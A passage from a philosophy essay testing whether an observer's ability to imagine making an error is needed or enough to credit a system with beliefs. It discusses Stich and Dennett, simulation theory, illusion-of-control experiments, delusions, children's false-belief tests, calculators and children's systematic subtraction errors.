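Other critics deny that interpretation needs rationality. Datteri (2026) argues that we can attribute mental states to a system without attributing rationality to it, and rationality without mental states. Bortolotti (2018), in *Agency without rationality*, points out that we still use people's beliefs to interpret and predict what they do when they are superstitious, prejudiced or stubbornly refuse to change their minds. These points count against requiring ideal rationality, but premise 1 requires only intelligibility, and superstition is intelligible to us because it is a very familiar human failing.

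Gibson (2010) raises a harder case in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, arguing that a mind could contain a module (a fairly self-contained mental subsystem) too irrational for charity to apply to it. A defender could answer that we would understand the rest of the person and treat the module as an exception. But if the module's states guide what the person does, it isn't obvious why we should stop calling them beliefs.

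The main problem for premise 2 is that many ordinary errors don't come from any belief or aim. We can see why the astronaut, having forgotten the asteroid, would set the controls as he did, but nothing he believed or wanted led him to forget it. Stich quotes Dennett as saying that predicting lapses is in principle beyond the scope of intentional explanation. Dennett allows that we sometimes predict them, as when we say that a chess player will forget about a knight once the queen moves. But he regards this as a loose generalisation about human weakness, and thinks that making it rigorous would require restating it in terms of design or physics.

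A weaker reading of premise 2 avoids this problem. It requires only that someone with the astronaut's beliefs and aims could easily forget, not that those beliefs and aims give him a reason for forgetting. But then we need a way to know which lapses such a person could easily have. Stich answers that we know this from our own case, which is more or less premise 3.

### The boy at the lemonade stand

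Stich and Dennett disagree about a lapse of this sort, in which the lemonade boy gives a customer two cents too little in change. Dennett's reply to Stich, *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), supplies the other figures. A glass costs 12 cents, the customer pays with a quarter, and the boy hands back a dime and a penny, which makes 11 cents instead of 13.

Before he handed over the coins, we would happily have said that the boy believed all of the following:

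- A quarter is worth 25 cents, and the lemonade costs 12.
- 25 − 12 = 13.
- A dime and a penny make 11 cents.

Once he has handed over the change, we also want to say that he believes it was right. That belief doesn't fit with his others, so it is natural to ask which of those he lacked at that moment.

Stich attributes the boy's error to weak mental arithmetic and doesn't describe the boy's beliefs any further, but he says the astronaut formed a mistaken belief about the setting because of a slip in the calculation. By analogy, the boy presumably miscalculated and came to believe that he owed 11 cents. Stich would consider this belief a fact about the boy, because he thinks beliefs are inner states that help to cause what people do.

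When the customer points out the error, Dennett says, we expect the boy to be surprised because he thought he had given the right change, to be embarrassed because he knows that 25 − 12 = 13 and that it's easy, and to hand over two more cents. All these predictions come from treating the boy as a rational believer. But Dennett thinks no list of beliefs will fit the moment of the slip. To explain the slip, we have to look at how the boy's brain does sums instead of at his beliefs and desires.

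This fits his general view, as Stich reports it in a book review, that a belief with a single, precise content is "a philosopher's myth". Bennett agrees, at least about cases where no evidence settles which of two things an animal believes.

But evidence could settle more than Dennett's answer suggests. Someone could ask the boy how much change he just gave. If he says "eleven", he probably got the subtraction wrong. If he says "thirteen", he probably subtracted correctly and then picked out the wrong coins. But if he says "I don't know, I just grabbed some change", Dennett seems to be right that there is no precise belief to find.

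The two views also differ on what it takes for the boy to have beliefs at all. Dennett can leave a gap in his intentional description of one moment without doubting that the boy has beliefs, because the surprise, the embarrassment and the extra two cents are all still predictable. Stich has no such gap, but he holds that there would be no beliefs at all if the human brain turned out to lack the kind of organisation our everyday notion of belief assumes. In that case, easily imagined errors would not show that anyone had beliefs. He also discusses a case that Dennett raised, in which some "people" are puppets controlled remotely by Martians. If the lemonade boy were one of them, his error would be as easy to imagine as before, but we would stop thinking that the puppet believed anything.

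So Dennett would not infer from a single slip he can't describe that the boy lacks beliefs, nor would Stich infer from a single slip he can easily imagine that the boy has them.

### Measuring others against ourselves

Stich's theory of belief talk supports premise 3 most directly. He develops it from the philosopher W. V. Quine's remark that when we report someone's belief, we project ourselves into his state of mind and say what would be natural for us in that state. In Stich's version, when I say that Anna believes the shop is shut, I mean that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead me to say sincerely, "The shop is shut."

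The similarity depends partly on what the person would infer. In his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, Stich discusses Mrs T, an elderly woman with severe memory loss who would still say that President McKinley was assassinated. She didn't know whether McKinley was dead or what an assassination was. It is hard to say that she believed McKinley was assassinated, even though she said so sincerely, because she didn't make the inferences that would surround our own belief.

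On this theory, we cannot comfortably say what a person believes if she reasons very differently from us. Failings we share cause no trouble. Stich calls this "Protagorean parochialism", after the ancient Greek philosopher Protagoras, who said that man is the measure of all things. Dennett instead measures people against an ideal of rationality, but Stich doubts that there is a usable ideal. He raises questions whose meaning is unclear, such as whether Descartes ought to have believed his theory that whirling vortices carry the planets, and whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right, that there is food there, or only that flicking its tongue would get it something tasty.

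Similarity comes in degrees, though. In an example Stich takes from Dennett, Jacques, a Frenchman, shoots his countryman Pierre dead in Trafalgar Square. Sherlock arrests him, Tom reads about it in *The Times*, and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, yet the killer and the newspaper readers can't be in exactly the same state. Stich says their states only need to be similar enough for what we are trying to communicate. If he is right, whether we can describe an error intentionally is also a matter of degree, and the "only" in the argument's conclusion is too strict.

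Fodor and Lepore have a different objection to theories like this. In their example, a three-year-old who hears her father talking about the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths could reasonably think that he has beliefs about it that she can't understand. But if having a belief means being in a state that would make *her* say certain things, she contradicts herself, because no state of hers would make her say anything about the subject. Worse, what her father can believe would depend on what she can say. They compare this to supposing that mountains exist only if you can say that they do.

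The imaginability criterion has the same problem. The child can't imagine making a subtle error about analytic truths, yet she is surely entitled to think that her father might be mistaken about them. The best reply is probably to restrict the criterion to specific attributions. The child may say that her father has some belief about the subject, but not which one. This saves the criterion from absurdity, but it also means that an observer could be entitled to call something a believer even if she couldn't imagine making any of its errors.

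Fodor and Lepore point out that there may be a plain fact about whether John is in the kind of state that would normally make Smith say it is raining. A defender of the criterion can use this to argue that belief talk can be relative to an observer without being subjective.

### Using one's own mind as a model

Stich's theory is about what we mean when we attribute beliefs, whereas *simulation theory* is about how we work out which beliefs to attribute. Its supporters hold that we understand other people by imagining ourselves in their situation and noting what we would think or do. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a version in 1986, and Alvin Goldman followed in 1989.

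Gordon pointed to chess players, who report visualising the board from the other side and treating the opponent's pieces as their own, even when the opponent is a computer. They then decide what they would play from that side, and expect the opponent to play it.

Goldman described the process in more mechanical terms. You feed pretend beliefs and desires into your own decision-making, and instead of acting on the resulting decision, you attribute it to the other person. He used an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which Mr Crane and Mr Tees get stuck in traffic and reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. Crane's flight left on time, but Tees's was delayed and left five minutes before they arrived. Nearly everyone says Tees will be more upset. Goldman doubted that people work this out from a general law about missed flights. He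 thought it much more likely that they imagine being each man and notice which is worse.

Simulation could work for errors too, because the person simulating shares many of the other person's weaknesses. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. If a friend gives the wrong answer, you can understand him without a theory of arithmetic errors. You consider the question yourself, feel drawn to "10 cents", and see how he could have stopped there.

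Heal offers less help with errors. She argued that the best way to predict what a friend will conclude about a leaking tap is to think about the tap. A theory of the friend's mind would have to include everything he might find relevant, and therefore most of what there is to know about taps. This is a good argument for simulation where people are thinking sensibly. But Heal restricts simulation to thoughts that follow from one another more or less rationally, and doesn't expect it to predict what drink or tiredness will do to someone. A slip like the lemonade boy's would often fall outside its range.

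### Whether a theory could replace imagination

Premise 3 is that we *have to* imagine making an error to understand it. But even if we usually understand each other through simulation, an observer might be able to learn enough about how a mind works to explain its errors without putting herself in its place.

In *Making Sense of Ourselves*, Dennett suspects that simulation itself depends on theory. If I pretend to be a suspension bridge and ask what I will do when the wind blows, my answer will depend on how much I know about the engineering of suspension bridges. If pretending to be a person works the same way, imagining what someone will do is only a vivid way of applying a theory.

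Goldman replies that people differ from bridges in the respect that matters. My mind makes decisions in roughly the same way as my neighbour's, whereas nothing in me works like a bridge. If I give my mind the same inputs as my neighbour's, it should produce similar outputs, whether or not I know how it works. This seems correct, and it explains why simulation can succeed without much theory. But the reply depends on the observer and the system being alike. It doesn't show that imagination is the only way to understand a mind that works differently, and experiments have found that people often fail to predict even other people's errors.

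Bennett shows in some detail how an observer could manage without it. Dennett had suggested that, when we watch an animal, we should begin by guessing that it thinks and wants what we would if we behaved like that. Bennett agrees that this would be a start, but he wants a method for improving on the guess. He considers an animal that catches flies and sometimes snaps up a piece of bark of about the same size and shape that the wind has blown past. An observer can proceed as follows:

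1. Collect the occasions on which the animal seems to be trying to get food, and check whether one kind of stimulus followed by one kind of movement covers them all. If a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, that is enough to explain what it does, and we have no grounds for attributing beliefs.
2. If no single stimulus covers the cases, look for what else they have in common. They may have only this in common: each situation resembles, as far as the animal's senses can tell, situations in which it could get food.
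3. Pick out the occasions on which the situation resembled those but contained no food. On those occasions, the animal thought that it could get food and was wrong.

The observer has now identified a false belief and explained how the animal came to have it, without needing to imagine snapping at bark. Bennett is only pretending that this animal's behaviour is complex enough to pass the second step, but a cat's or a crow's might well be.

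A defender of premise 3 could say that the observer still draws on her own mind, because she has to judge which situations are similar and knows from her own case what it is like to mistake one thing for another. This objection has some force, but she can check similarity by experiment, for instance by showing dummies of different sizes to the animal and recording which ones it snaps at. If her judgement about what looks like a fly is wrong for this animal, she can use the results to correct it.

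*What is folk psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft, 1994) draws a distinction that makes the possibility of a replacement easier to see. "Folk psychology" can mean a theory that each of us supposedly has stored in our heads, or a theory implicit in the way we talk about minds. Simulation theorists may be right that we don't have the first kind, but somebody could still write down the second and apply it to a creature she couldn't simulate.

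### Four meanings of "could imagine"

How much this weakens the criterion depends on what it means for an observer to be able to imagine making an error. It might mean that she could make the error herself, that she can imagine what making it would be like from the inside, that she can reconstruct the reasoning behind it, or that she could have predicted it. When one adult is thinking about another, an error that meets one of these conditions usually meets the others, but in less ordinary cases it may meet only some. The answers below are for an adult observer with normal colour vision.

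| Error | Could make it herself | Could feel her way into it | Could reconstruct the reasoning | Could have predicted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lemonade boy gives 11 cents instead of 13 | Yes | Yes | Roughly | No, only that he will slip sometimes |
| A colour-blind electrician joins a red wire to a green one | Not with her own eyes | Partly | Yes | Yes, if she knows about his eyesight |
| Bennett's animal snaps at a piece of bark | No | Hardly | Yes, as far as it has any | Yes, after some study |
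| A change machine keeps back two pennies stuck in its chute | No | No | No, as there is none | Yes, if she knows about the pennies |

The first meaning is the closest to Stich's remark about mistakes we can't readily imagine ourselves making, but it is too strict. It rules out the electrician, who is plainly making a mistake. It also has the odd consequence that as an accountant gets better at arithmetic, and there are fewer errors she could still make, she loses the right to say that her pupils have miscalculated. She could say that she *would have* made the error at their age, and our observer could say that she would have made the electrician's error with his eyes. But if observers may imagine having a different age or different eyes, they need a reason not to change everything else about themselves too. Otherwise they could imagine being the system itself, and so imagine making any error.

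Predictability is a poor test of whether an error justifies attributing beliefs. An engineer can predict exactly how much a jammed change machine will pay out, but this gives her no reason to say that the machine believes anything. We also understand most slips afterwards even though we couldn't have predicted them. For example, when Paul walks into the party, nobody expects him to say something false about a man drinking water.

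The two middle meanings remain. If "imagining making an error" means reconstructing the reasoning behind it, premise 3 is true but adds almost nothing to premise 2, because seeing how someone with certain beliefs and aims would come to make an error is the same as reconstructing that reasoning. If it means imagining the error from the inside, premise 3 adds something new, and simulation theory supports it as a description of what people usually do. But it is false as a requirement, because an observer can understand the fly-catching animal's error, and to a lesser extent the electrician's, without being able to imagine it from the inside.

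A defender can keep the argument by requiring only that an observer be able to reconstruct the error. But a patient observer with a good theory of a very strange mind could then meet this criterion for every error it made, even if she could never imagine making any of them herself.

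## Counterexamples: unimaginable human errors and imaginable machine faults

Under the imaginability criterion, an observer may ascribe beliefs only where she could imagine making the errors herself. A person whose errors baffle other people would be a counterexample, since people plainly have beliefs. If imaginable errors are also enough to show that something has beliefs, then a device without beliefs that makes such errors would be a counterexample too.

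In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal*, Stich (1985) applied his remark about errors we can't imagine making to three groups of psychology experiments. He offered the subjects' errors as examples of errors we can imagine making, and so can comfortably describe in intentional terms.

### Langer's lottery tickets

The psychologist Ellen Langer thought that people become overconfident about pure chance when it has some features of skill, such as competition or choice. Langer (1975) reported a series of studies on this in *The Illusion of Control*. In the best-known one, as Clark and Wohl (2021) describe it, office workers could buy a lottery ticket for $1. The tickets were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven workers chose their own card, while the others took whichever card the seller handed them.

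On the morning of the lottery, the seller tried to buy the tickets back. Workers who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for those who hadn't, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

Stich and Nichols (1992) used this result against simulation theory in *Folk Psychology*. Stich had asked several large undergraduate classes to imagine being in each position and say what price they would want. Almost nobody predicted what the office workers did.

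This is a problem for simulation theory because, if I use my own mind as a model of yours, any quirk we share should show up in my prediction automatically. If I predict from a theory instead, I will get the wrong answer when the theory leaves out the quirk. So if the students had the same quirk as the office workers and still didn't predict it, they were probably relying on a theory.

Stich and Nichols also describe shoppers who judged the quality of several identical nightgowns or pairs of tights. The shoppers strongly preferred the ones on the right and denied, with some annoyance, that position had influenced them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* reports Nisbett and Wilson's related finding that people mispredict their own behaviour in the same circumstances in which they invent explanations for it.

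One could object that the students had too little to go on, since hearing about a lottery in a lecture hall is not much like holding a ticket. Nichols, Stich and two colleagues therefore showed observers a videotape of a person receiving a ticket, answering some grammar questions, and writing down a selling price. The observers had the same answer sheets and had to predict both the grammar answers and the price. The ticket-holders in this experiment did show Langer's difference in prices, but the observers failed to predict it.

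Anton Kühberger and three colleagues then tried to reproduce the effect in four experiments and failed every time. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, quotes their remark that they could find no replication of Langer's ticket study in the literature. Kühberger's team suggested that the effect might not exist, or might depend on an unknown combination of circumstances that the observers had missed. They added that seeing the ticket-holder on screen might have led observers to study his behaviour instead of simulating him.

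Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, replied that the tape showed everything relevant, and that we can usually see the people whose behaviour we predict. If seeing people stops us from simulating them, simulation explains very little of everyday life. They also said it doesn't matter whether the effect is hard to produce, because it did occur in their experiment and the observers didn't predict it.

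That last reply seems hasty. If the prices differed only because a few people with high hopes happened to land in the group that chose, an observer could not have foreseen the difference. Simulation is supposed to show how people tend to react, and it can't show which group an experimenter will put each person in.

Later studies make the original effect look doubtful. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one of them, people either chose three numbers from 1 to 6 or received them at random, then rated their chance of winning on a nine-point scale. The averages were 5.49 for those who chose and 5.45 for those who didn't. In another, people could bet up to 50 cents on a number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average.

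In their last experiment, a computer put a dollar in one of three boxes at random, and participants estimated the probability that it was in each box. *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 3,064 people. The table shows the share of people in each condition who gave the boxes unequal probabilities.

| | Before anyone had a box | After receiving a box | After choosing a box |
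|---|---|---|---|
| Klusowski and colleagues | 24% | 36% | 19% |
| Monson and colleagues | 20.7% | 22.2% | 22.0% |

Choosing a box didn't make people any more likely to get the odds wrong. But in the larger study, about a fifth of people thought some boxes were better than others, even though the instructions said all three had equal chances. Superstitious people were more likely to think so. Readers will differ in how easily they can imagine making that error.

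Klusowski and colleagues suggest that Langer's office workers may have wanted $8.67 for a ticket because they liked the football player they had picked, or because they expected to regret selling a ticket that went on to win. Neither reason involves a mistake about the odds. If either explanation is right, Stich's students failed to predict a sensible preference, and we learn little about errors from the case.

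### Unforeseen is not the same as unimaginable

Two other results avoid this problem. The first, which Nichols and colleagues describe, is an experiment by Loewenstein and Adler. Students looked at a mug with their university's logo on it, and some predicted how much money they would want for it if they owned it. Then everyone got a mug. In one group the average prediction was $3.73, but the same people wanted $5.40 on average once they had the mug. Students who hadn't made a prediction wanted $6.46. A difference between the predictor's mind and the other person's can't explain the error, because they were the same person.

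The second result concerns beliefs directly. Lee Ross and his colleagues asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them false feedback on their accuracy. Afterwards, the experimenters explained the deception and showed each person the instruction sheet that had fixed their score in advance. People who had heard they were doing very well still rated their ability higher than the others did. Stich and Nichols point out that this surprised a generation of social psychologists, who had assumed they could undo a false belief by explaining the trick.

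The suicide-note experiment is also one of the three that Stich offered in 1985 as showing errors we *can* imagine ourselves making. I don't think this is a contradiction, but the two uses of the experiment rely on different meanings of "could imagine". Hardly anyone foresees the error. But once you hear about it, you can see how someone who has just thought of several reasons why she is a good judge of character might still believe them after her score is discredited, and that you would probably have done the same.

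These experiments therefore refute the criterion only if imagining an error means being able to predict it. They also weaken simulation theory's support for the criterion. Heal can protect simulation from these results by restricting it to more or less rational thinking, but simulation then doesn't help us understand errors. *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (Stich and Nichols 1997) replies to her that "simulation" now covers so many different processes that it isn't useful to ask which side has won.

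### Delusions

Delusions are a harder case, because we often can't imagine having them even after someone has described them. The psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers argued in *General Psychopathology* (1913) that empathy fails completely for some of them. We can see how a severely depressed man's mood led him to believe that he has ruined his family, but according to Jaspers, we can't understand how a *primary delusion* arises.

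Kurt Schneider, a psychiatrist who built on Jaspers's work, described a patient who saw a dog raise its front paw to him outside a convent and took this as a divine revelation. Most of us can imagine seeing the dog, and perhaps also having a revelation, but we can't find in ourselves any step from one to the other. Jaspers thought that we could at best explain such experiences by their causes, as we would explain a fever.

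If Jaspers was right, the criterion implies that we can't say the patient *believed* he had received a revelation. Yet nearly everyone describes him that way, and Jaspers himself described delusions as false judgements held with extraordinary conviction.

In *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009), Bortolotti defends the ordinary description of delusions as beliefs. Philosophers who reject this description point out that delusions fit badly with the rest of what the person thinks and don't shift in response to evidence, and that the person can't give good reasons for them and often fails to act on them. She replies that ordinary beliefs can have all of these defects. A racist may keep his prejudice after meeting any number of counterexamples, and many people fail to act on principles they sincerely profess. In her view, delusions are more irrational than these beliefs but are the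 same kind of state.

Gregory Currie holds instead that someone with a delusion mistakes something he imagines for a belief. Germán Berrios has called delusions "empty speech acts", meaning that they sound like assertions but don't express a belief. People with the *Capgras delusion* say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a spouse. Many of them never call the police or look for the missing person, which is odd if they believe what they say, and these views can explain why. But others do act on the delusion, and some have attacked the supposed impostor. In those cases at least, Bortolotti's view seems much more plausible.

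Neither side in this debate relies on whether we can imagine having the delusion. Currie looks at how the delusion affects the person's thinking and behaviour. If a patient's delusion were easy to imagine but had no effect on anything he did, Currie would have just as good a reason to deny that it was a belief.

The Capgras delusion also shows that our ability to make sense of an error can change. In 1990, Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed that people with the delusion still recognise faces but no longer have the usual emotional response to familiar ones. Later tests supported this by showing that familiar faces, which normally cause a tiny increase in sweating, did not do so in these patients. If a woman looked exactly like your wife but felt like a stranger, it would be fairly natural to think she was not your wife.

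This explains why the thought occurs to the patient, but not why he keeps it when his wife, family and doctor tell him it is false. Some people with damage to the front of the brain also lack the emotional response but don't have the delusion, so something else must have gone wrong in the patient. Psychologists can reconstruct about half of this error, but nobody concludes from this that the patient only half believes the delusion.

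### A toad and some four-year-olds

Animals make errors that are at least as hard for us to imagine. Stich retells a case from the biologist John Alcock about a species of toad that can learn to avoid a foul-tasting millipede after trying one. But if someone rolls metal pellets past the same toad, it keeps eating them until it is full of metal.

No human observer could imagine eating one pellet after another, as the toad does. But we can explain the toad's behavior quite easily, because small moving things are usually food and the pellets have no nasty taste to warn it off. Stich says that, with only a bit of anthropomorphism, we could say the toad infers each time that the pellet is good to eat.

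Whether a toad's swallowing pellets is a counterexample depends on whether toads have beliefs, which is far from obvious. Bennett would ask whether a single stimulus followed by a single movement accounts for everything the toad does about food. If "snap at small moving things unless they taste bad" covers it all, he would say we have no grounds for attributing beliefs. He could reach that conclusion without considering how strange it would be for us to swallow the pellets.

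Nobody has similar doubts about young children. *Folk Psychology* describes experiments by Heinz Wimmer and colleagues in which two children sat with a closed box between them. One child looked inside, and an experimenter asked the other whether the first child knew what was in the box. Most three-year-olds and some four-year-olds said no. In another version, the children agreed that the other child had looked but still often said that she didn't know. When they had looked themselves, they had no trouble saying that they knew.

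Slightly older children made a more subtle error. A child and another person saw that a container held only chocolate nuts. The experimenter then moved one nut into an opaque bag, out of sight of one of them, and told that person about the move. When four-year-olds hadn't seen the move themselves, they worked out that the bag contained a chocolate nut. But when the other person hadn't seen it, most four-year-olds said that person didn't know what was in the bag.

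An adult who puts herself in the four-year-old's place gets the right answer, so this doesn't help her understand the wrong one. The experimenters suggested that four-year-olds make this error because they have learned that people know what they see, but not yet that people know what they can work out. The three-year-olds seemed to credit the other child with knowledge only if she had said something correct about what was in the box.

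These explanations are theories about how children think, and the experimenters didn't need to remember how it felt to be four. We say without hesitation that the child wrongly believes the other person doesn't know. This seems to me the clearest counterexample to requiring that an observer be able to imagine what it is like to make an error.

### Faults that anyone could imagine

Things that have no beliefs also produce plenty of errors that we can easily imagine making ourselves. One example is a calculator that prints 388 for 17 × 24 because its carrying circuit has failed. Another is an alarm clock that rings an hour early on the morning the clocks go back, since anyone could forget to change the time.

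A defender might say that these aren't the errors we imagine. When we imagine getting 388, we imagine *forgetting* to carry, and the calculator hasn't forgotten anything. This is true, but it brings back the circularity problem, because the defender would have to know whether the machine could forget before saying which error it had made.

Turing's machine that gets sums wrong on purpose is a worse problem, because somebody designed its errors to look human. In an example from his 1950 paper, the player in the imitation game takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621 instead of 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the mistake, but you get the same answer if you add the columns by hand and forget to carry the 1 into the hundreds.

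A few lines of code could reproduce the schoolchild's errors. Suppose a program works out the correct product, then spoils one answer in twenty, and in a fifth of those cases does so by leaving out a carry, which turns 408 into 388. These are the error rates we invented for the child earlier. The answer 388 favoured the child over a randomly corrupted table by about 900 to 1, but it doesn't favour the child over this program, because each gives that answer with probability 0.01. The program could run for years without giving an answer that a child might not have given, so collecting more of its errors wouldn't help us tell the two apart.

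A program like this refutes the claim that imaginable errors are sufficient for belief, both for a single answer and for the whole system. You could object that the errors do reflect beliefs, namely the programmer's beliefs about how children add. That is a good reason not to attribute those beliefs to the program, as with the people who turn out to be Martian puppets. But we learn whose beliefs they are by finding out where the errors came from, and the errors are no harder to imagine once we know. Language models may also pick up human-looking slips from their training text, without anyone deliberately putting them there.

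The thermostat is a less clear case, because Dennett grants it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, though partly as a joke. A thermostat hanging in a patch of sunlight might turn the heating off while the rest of the house is freezing. A person sitting there might make the same mistake and decide that the house was warm enough.

Dennett points out that a thermostat's mechanism could be connected to a water tank or a train, to control the water level or the speed. We could imagine its errors just as easily then, since we misjudge water levels and speeds too. So how easily we can imagine the error depends on what someone has connected the mechanism to. Before crediting the device with beliefs about the room in a more serious sense, Dennett would want it to have more ways to detect the cold, such as seeing people shiver, and more ways to respond, such as buying fuel.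 A thermostat with all these abilities might still get the temperature wrong because of the sun.

### Who is doing the imagining

So far, "an observer" has mostly meant an ordinary adult. But observers differ widely, so under the criterion the same system can count as a believer for one observer and not for another.

Leaving aside the doubts about Langer's result, the students at the start of Stich's lecture can't imagine asking $8.67 for a ticket because they chose it. By the end, some of them can, although nothing has happened to the office workers in the meantime. Similarly, a neurologist who has read about emotional responses to faces can make some sense of the Capgras delusion, while the patient's husband, who has lived with her for thirty years, may find it completely incomprehensible.

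Expertise doesn't always help. In the *selection task*, which Stich takes from the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird, you see four half-covered cards and have to say which ones you need to uncover to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also has a circle on the right. You need the card showing a circle on the left and the card showing no circle on the right, because its left half might hide a circle. Only 5 of 128 university students got this right.

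The experimenters then asked some participants who had picked only the card with a circle on the left to uncover both necessary cards. These participants found a circle under each. Many agreed that the card with no circle on the right proved the rule false, but still insisted that they hadn't needed to see it. A novice finds their original answer so natural that she doesn't realise it is an error. A logician can see the error, but she may not have been tempted by it for decades, and their insistence may baffle her.

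People can fail to imagine someone else making an error that they have made themselves. In an experiment by Josef Perner and colleagues, children who saw a Smarties box said that it contained Smarties, then learned that it contained a pencil. Most of the younger children failed to predict that a friend who saw the closed box would also think it contained Smarties. More than half of these children remembered having thought so themselves a few minutes earlier.

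At the other extreme, Dennett follows a suggestion by Robert Nozick and imagines Martians who know so much physics that they can predict the stock market from the movements of particles, without ever thinking of anyone as buying or selling. We might seem mere objects to them, as thermostats do to engineers.

Dennett argues that Martians who could predict human behavior from physics alone, without attributing beliefs, would still miss something real. Suppose a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares. The Martians predict every movement of the broker's fingers, but they don't notice that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market.

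In a second example, Mrs Gardner answers the phone, asks her husband whether he is bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that two people will arrive by car within the hour with a bottle. A Martian can match this only by calculating what will happen at every road junction on the way. Dennett concludes that the patterns we describe in terms of beliefs exist whether or not anyone looks for them.

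Suppose that the Martians never make mistakes in arithmetic and can't imagine making one. Dennett has a human disguise himself as a Martian and learn their language so that they will take him for a believer. Under the imaginability criterion, he would stop counting as a believer the first time he forgot to carry a 1, even though the predictions about Mrs Gardner's dinner would still come true.

### The charge of chauvinism

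In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block called theories *chauvinist* if they deny mental states to systems that have them, and *liberal* if they attribute mental states to systems that lack them. The criterion seems chauvinist about young children and people with delusions, and liberal about calculators.

Chauvinism is the more worrying of the two, partly because failures of imagination often come from a lack of information. Stich quotes a passage from Nisbett and Ross about the Azande of central Africa, some of whom used fowl droppings to treat ringworm. An outsider might find this bizarre until she learned that droppings look like ringworm and that the Azande expected cures to resemble diseases. Nisbett and Ross think people in modern societies make the same assumption when they explain things like crime or success by causes that resemble them. An observer who denied that the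 Azande had beliefs about medicine would have done so out of ignorance.

A defender could reply that we should ask what an ideal observer could imagine, rather than what you or I could, so that everyone gets the same answer. But the answer depends on what she is ideal at. If she is a perfect reasoner, and imagining an error means that she could make it herself, then she can't imagine any errors and nobody who makes one has beliefs. If she has perfect knowledge, and imagining means predicting or reconstructing, then she can account for every error, including the pennies in the chute. To exclude the pennies, we would have to require that there be some reasoning for her to reconstruct, but whether there is any is what we were trying to find out. And if she has perfect empathy, we have no way to check whether she has understood the toad correctly.

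A more modest test would be whether *some* normal adult could imagine the error. This handles the students and the baffled husband, but not the Martians, whose normal adults would still have to exclude us. Stich's suggestion that we defer to experts about what counts as good reasoning doesn't help here, because experts may know better than we do which answers are wrong without knowing better which mistakes are easy to make.

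She could instead restrict the criterion to our *right* to ascribe beliefs. On this view, the Capgras patient may well believe that her husband is an impostor, but an observer who can't imagine the error isn't entitled to say so. As before, the criterion would then support no conclusion about whether a system actually has beliefs, which is what most people want to know about a machine.

I also doubt that it is true, even as a claim about entitlement. If imagining an error means predicting it, Ross and his colleagues had no right to describe any result that surprised them. If it means empathizing with whoever made the error, Wimmer and his colleagues had no right to say what the four-year-olds thought. Requiring only that we can reconstruct the reasoning is better, but it still seems too strong. If a woman locks her husband out of the house and screams at him to say where her real husband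 is, he is surely entitled to say that she thinks he is an impostor, even if he has no idea how she came to think so.

The remaining option is to apply the criterion one episode at a time. An error that we can't imagine making would leave a gap in our description of that moment, but we could still ascribe beliefs the rest of the time. This is close to how Dennett treats the boy at the lemonade stand, and it is much less harsh on people with delusions. But if we have to be able to imagine the error from the inside, the gap will come exactly where a psychiatrist has the most to say. She wants to say that Schneider's patient believed the dog had brought him a revelation, and to predict from this that he might go back to the convent. If reconstructing the error is enough, we can fill more of the gaps, but we can also fill the gaps in our description of the toad.

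Judging errors by episode doesn't help with the calculator, because 388 is a single episode and anyone can imagine it. It also doesn't settle how to judge a system as a whole. If a machine gives sensible answers all day but one in every hundred is incomprehensible, someone has to decide whether that is too many, because the criterion sets no threshold. Stich said only that we grow reluctant to ascribe beliefs as bizarre mistakes accumulate. People reach that point after different numbers of mistakes.

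## Systematic errors as evidence of an inner rule

Few adults can imagine making the four-year-olds' error about the chocolate nut, but we can explain it by supposing that the children think people know only what they have seen. We can also use this to predict what the children will say about the next bag.

This suggests a rival to the imaginability criterion. On this view, an error supports describing a system in terms of beliefs if a rule or assumption inside the system explains the error, whether or not any observer could imagine making it. Such errors are *systematic*, meaning that they recur in a pattern that one rule would produce. Because the view doesn't depend on who is watching, it avoids the problem raised by the Martian and baffled-husband cases. Children's subtraction is a good test case because researchers have been collecting children's wrong answers since the 1920s.

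### The smaller digit from the larger

Suppose a pupil answers 523 − 147 = 424 and 602 − 437 = 235. In each column she has subtracted the smaller digit from the larger, whichever was on top. In the first problem that gives 7 − 3 = 4, 4 − 2 = 2 and 5 − 1 = 4, and in the second it gives 7 − 2 = 5, 3 − 0 = 3 and 6 − 4 = 2. The correct answers are 376 and 165, so hers are 48 and 70 too high, and the two errors look unrelated until the columns are checked.

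We can predict from this rule that she will write 517 for 851 − 368. Someone guessing three-digit numbers at random would write that about once in 900 tries. We can also predict that she will get 875 − 342 right, because no digit in the bottom row is larger than the one above it. The last column below shows a different faulty rule, in which a pupil borrows a ten for one column but never subtracts one from the next.

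| Sum | Correct answer | Smaller digit from larger | Borrows without paying back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 523 − 147 | 376 | 424 | 486 |
| 602 − 437 | 165 | 235 | 275 |
| 851 − 368 | 483 | 517 | 593 |
| 875 − 342 | 533 | 533 | 533 |
| 143 − 28 | 115 | 125 | 125 |

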